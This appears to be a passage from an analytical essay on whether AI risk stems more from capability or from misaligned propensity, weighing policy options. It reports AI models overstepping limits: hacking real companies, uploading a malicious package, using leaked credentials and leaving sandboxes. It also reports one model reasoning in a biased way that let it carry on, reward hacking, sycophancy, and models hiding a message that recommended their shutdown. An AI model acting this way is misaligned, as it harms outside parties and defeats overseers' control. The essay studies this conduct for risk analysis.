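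Finally, the proportional result applies to the expected number of harms, which can differ greatly from the chance of at least one. Suppose systems have 10,000 independent opportunities to cause a catastrophe, with a 0.1% chance each time. At least one catastrophe is almost certain. If propensity falls by 90%, the expected number falls from 10 to 1, but the chance of at least one is still 63%. A 90% reduction may therefore be far too small for harms that would be intolerable even once.

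### Incompetence or a wrong aim

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In each test, Claude had to break into a practice machine and find a secret piece of text. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

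In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of how far misalignment was involved in a set of incidents. In the worst one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

The break-in probably needed the model's ability, its recklessness and the configuration error. A less skilled model would have failed, a more cautious one would have stopped, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been properly isolated. Each cause therefore has full causal strength, as the British and the Prussians each did at Waterloo.

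A single cause can still explain narrower facts. The configuration error explains why Claude attacked real companies rather than simulated ones. Recklessness explains why Mythos 5 carried on when an equally skilled but more cautious model would have stopped. But this kind of behaviour doesn't require a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

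It is harder to tell whether Claude made an honest mistake. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. By September Anthropic had evidence against this. When it showed the same outputs one at a time to other copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but did not do so during a task that a correct interpretation would have ended. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning.

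Claude Opus 4.7 went wrong in another way, by assuming it had permission to attack a target it recognised as a real company. Anthropic reran the episode with changes to what the model saw. When shown proof that the company was real, the model still accessed or attacked the system in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% originally. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The model could evidently respect a limit when someone pointed it out, but it had not checked whether there was one.

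These experiments suggest how to tell incompetence from a wrong aim. If a system fails at a problem, we can give it the same problem in circumstances where it has no reason to fail. If it then succeeds, it already had the ability. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* applies this distinction to coding assistants that delete files their users wanted to keep. The assistants are able to leave the files alone, but in training they learned to make the tests pass, which is not always what the user wants.

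A loss of capability can also be mistaken for misalignment. Retraining can make a model forget facts, and a test may then score its wrong answers as deception. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) checked for this by correlating changes in four kinds of misbehaviour with changes in capability, and found correlations from −0.27 to −0.04. Models that lost more capability tended to score slightly worse on misbehaviour, but the link was too weak to explain most of it.

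Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide errors into shares instead of looking for one explanation. They give a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 0, and a model's answers average 3 with a variance of 16. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 9 + 16 = 25, so bias accounts for 36% of it and variance for 64%. These are true shares because both parts are measured in squared error, which gives them the common unit that Sober requires.

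Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer. The effect of model size depended on the task. In the Qwen3 family, variance made up a smaller share of larger models' error on easy questions and a larger share on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will sometimes resemble industrial accidents and will less often come from consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

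But the split between bias and variance doesn't match the split between misalignment and incompetence. A model that has learned a false fact gives the same wrong answer every time, which counts as bias even though the error comes from ignorance. The shares also describe how often errors occur, not how much harm they do. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude worked on the assigned exercise for 10 to 34 hours per run. Random mistakes could be far more common than failures like these and still do less damage.

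### Differences between models

After the incidents, Anthropic tested eight Claude models in simulations. One was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Others were coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the enclosure that isolates it from other systems.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
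|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of these models, yet it did severe harm less than half as often as Mythos 5 and never tried to leave the sandbox. Differences in capability therefore can't explain the pattern. Differences in propensity are the obvious alternative, but the models would have to differ in more than one propensity, because Sonnet 4.6 was the worst model in one column and among the better ones in the other.

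Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order, because an automated tester ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Also, the models did severe harm only when they had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake.

Another Anthropic simulation separated willingness from skill more clearly. The company recreated part of an attack in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it deliberately made the hacking easy. None of the eight models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat at its tasks attacked in 38% of runs.

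Other researchers have found that models with similar capabilities can have different propensities. *VirtualCrime* (2026) had models play criminals in a simulated world. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out individual steps almost equally well, but differed widely in how readily they did more harm than the task required.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* measures propensities with easy questions, so that a lack of ability would seldom affect the answers. The researchers instructed twelve models to lean one way or the other, for example towards or away from risk. In most cases, the correlation between the instruction and the measured propensity was at least 0.9. Since too much of a propensity can be as bad as too little, the paper models success as most likely when the propensity falls within an "ideal band".

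The same researchers tested whether propensities help predict which tasks a model will get right. They started with a predictor that used 18 measures of the capabilities each task demands. Adding propensities raised its score on unfamiliar benchmarks by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain on familiar benchmarks was not significant. The benchmarks were mostly exams and reasoning puzzles, which give a model little opportunity to do harm, so this small gain doesn't measure propensity's share of AI risk.

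Järviniemi and colleagues studied what makes a model behave badly on one occasion and not another. They put 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces where a model could do something its users would not approve of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. They varied 12 features of the situation at random and collected 628,653 responses. Six of the features, including a conflict with human goals and a threat to replace the system, were strategic, meaning they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals. The other six, such as the date and how the instructions told the model to reason, were not strategic.

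The strategic features accounted for slightly more than half of what the 12 features could explain, and between 30% and 70% in most models. The formula for this percentage is the Shapley value for two groups of causes, although Järviniemi and colleagues do not call it that. They admit it is unclear what the figure means. As with the hundred colonial powers, the percentage would change if the features varied by different amounts. It also divides only the influences on propensity and gives no share to capability.

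The answer could be different if we compare models built several years apart. Models of the same generation may differ more in propensity than in capability, but models from 2020 could not have carried out Anthropic's worst incident however reckless they were. Capability therefore probably better explains why AI systems can do more damage now than in 2020. Either answer is local in Lewontin's sense, because it depends on which models we compare.

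### Whether capability changes propensity

Evidence on whether more capable systems are more misaligned is mixed, which makes it hard to predict how a limit on capability would affect propensity. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews studies in which larger models were more sycophantic (readier to tell people what they want to hear) but better at judging how likely they were to be right. In one family of models that can interpret images, sycophancy about images rose from 72% to 95% between the versions with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while errors from relying on language shortcuts fell from 28% to 5%.

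Canale also measured how much training it takes to bring a particular risk below a fixed level:

effort = a × N^α

The training needed to correct a behaviour is modelled as aN^α, where N is the number of parameters, a is a constant and α sets how fast the training grows with model size. If α is below 1, the training grows more slowly than the model. In a family of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for false answers, 0.48 for risky stated dispositions and 0.89 for sycophancy. By these figures, a model 100 times larger would need about 20% less training to correct false answers, 9 times as much for risky stated dispositions and 60 times as much for sycophancy.

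The figure for sycophancy was too uncertain for Canale to say whether size helps. For false answers and dispositions, the effort needed for correction grew faster among larger models than among smaller ones, so the averages may be too optimistic for even larger models. Canale makes no claim about today's most advanced systems. The exponents describe how hard a propensity is to correct, not how strong it was before correction.

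The effect of an alignment method can reverse as models grow. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that train a model to behave more consistently. Among models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, the training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 58% of runs. Among models with 70 billion, it did so in no runs, and reward hacking rose by 23% on average. Yet the same training reduced another kind of misalignment in all ten runs with the larger models, compared with 61% of runs with the smaller ones. This is an interaction, because the effect of the training depends on the size of the model.

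Järviniemi and colleagues grouped their 23 models by capability and found no clear trend in how much the strategic features mattered. However, more capable models reacted more strongly to a conflict between their goals and people's. Some of that reaction may be harmless, since the newest Claude models often responded to the conflict by asking the user for clarification. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, says that unsafe propensities "tend to emerge unpredictably as models scale", which seems to fit the results so far. We would have to measure how capability affects each propensity, for each training method, before including the effect in a forecast.

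### Why forecasters disagree

Two forecasters can agree that a cause is essential, so that belief doesn't explain why their estimates differ. Suppose one puts capability at 0.5 and propensity at 0.5, for a risk of 25%, while the other puts capability at 0.4 and propensity at 0.005, for a risk of 0.2%. The first estimate is 125 times the second. Their figures differ by a factor of 1.25 for capability and 100 for propensity, so on a log scale, propensity accounts for 95% of the disagreement and capability for 5%.

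This division is legitimate because both forecasters multiply the same two factors and the second forecaster's figures provide the baseline. But it describes their opinions, so if both are wrong about capability in the same way, the division won't reveal the error.

To find out what forecasters in general disagree about, we would need many of them to estimate capability and propensity separately, using the same definitions, rather than just forecast the total risk. The experts who worked with Murray and colleagues did estimate factors separately, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. That may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. The exercise also concerned misuse rather than misalignment.

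Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that propensity is a major source of disagreement about loss of control. Experts disagree about how to apply theories of what intelligent agents tend to seek, and critics have called the experiments on propensity anecdotal. The explanation is plausible, but nobody can say what percentage of the disagreement it accounts for without the separate estimates.

### Limiting capability and improving alignment

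People who call capability or misalignment the main driver are often recommending a policy. The case for limiting capability is strongest when we don't know a system's propensities. Anthropic did not learn from its pre-release tests how reckless Mythos 5 was. A system that can't break into a company's network won't do so, even if tests missed its propensity to try. Limits on dangerous capabilities also reduce misuse, which better-aligned aims would not prevent if the harmful motive is the user's.

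The main drawback of limiting capabilities is that the same capabilities are useful. Redwood Research expects companies to give powerful systems wide access because it will be very productive. A limit also doesn't change a model's propensity. *VirtualCrime* warns against calling a model safer merely because it scores lower on dangerous capabilities, since later training or better tools could supply what it lacks. Developers can avoid some of the loss of usefulness by restricting a system's access instead of its capabilities. Proper isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents without making Claude any less capable.

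The case for improving alignment is that it can reduce risk without giving up useful abilities. In the simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions 60% less often than Mythos 5, although it was more capable. If the product model held, a limit on capability would have to cut the chance that the AI could cause the harm by 60% to achieve the same reduction.

Anthropic also has experimental evidence that alignment training works. It continued training a copy of a partly trained Mythos 5 with more exercises in appropriate behaviour, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

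The company had tried some early exercises of this kind before the release but left them out. It had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. So alignment can have drawbacks too, or developers can believe it does, and either may be enough to stop them from pursuing it.

Limiting capability can also help with alignment by giving researchers more time. Anthropic gives this as a reason for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, since it does not yet know how to make much more powerful systems reliably aligned. For the argument to work, researchers must use the time well and enough developers must slow down for the delay to matter, but capability need not be the larger cause of the risk.

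The choice between policies can depend as much on how reliable they are as on how large their effects would be. Suppose the policy that cuts propensity by 90% has a 50% chance of working and otherwise does nothing, while the policy that halves capability is certain to work. Improving alignment then removes 45% of the risk on average, limiting capability removes 50%, and doing both removes 72.5%. Two people could agree on what causes AI risk and still choose different policies because they disagree about whether alignment training will work.
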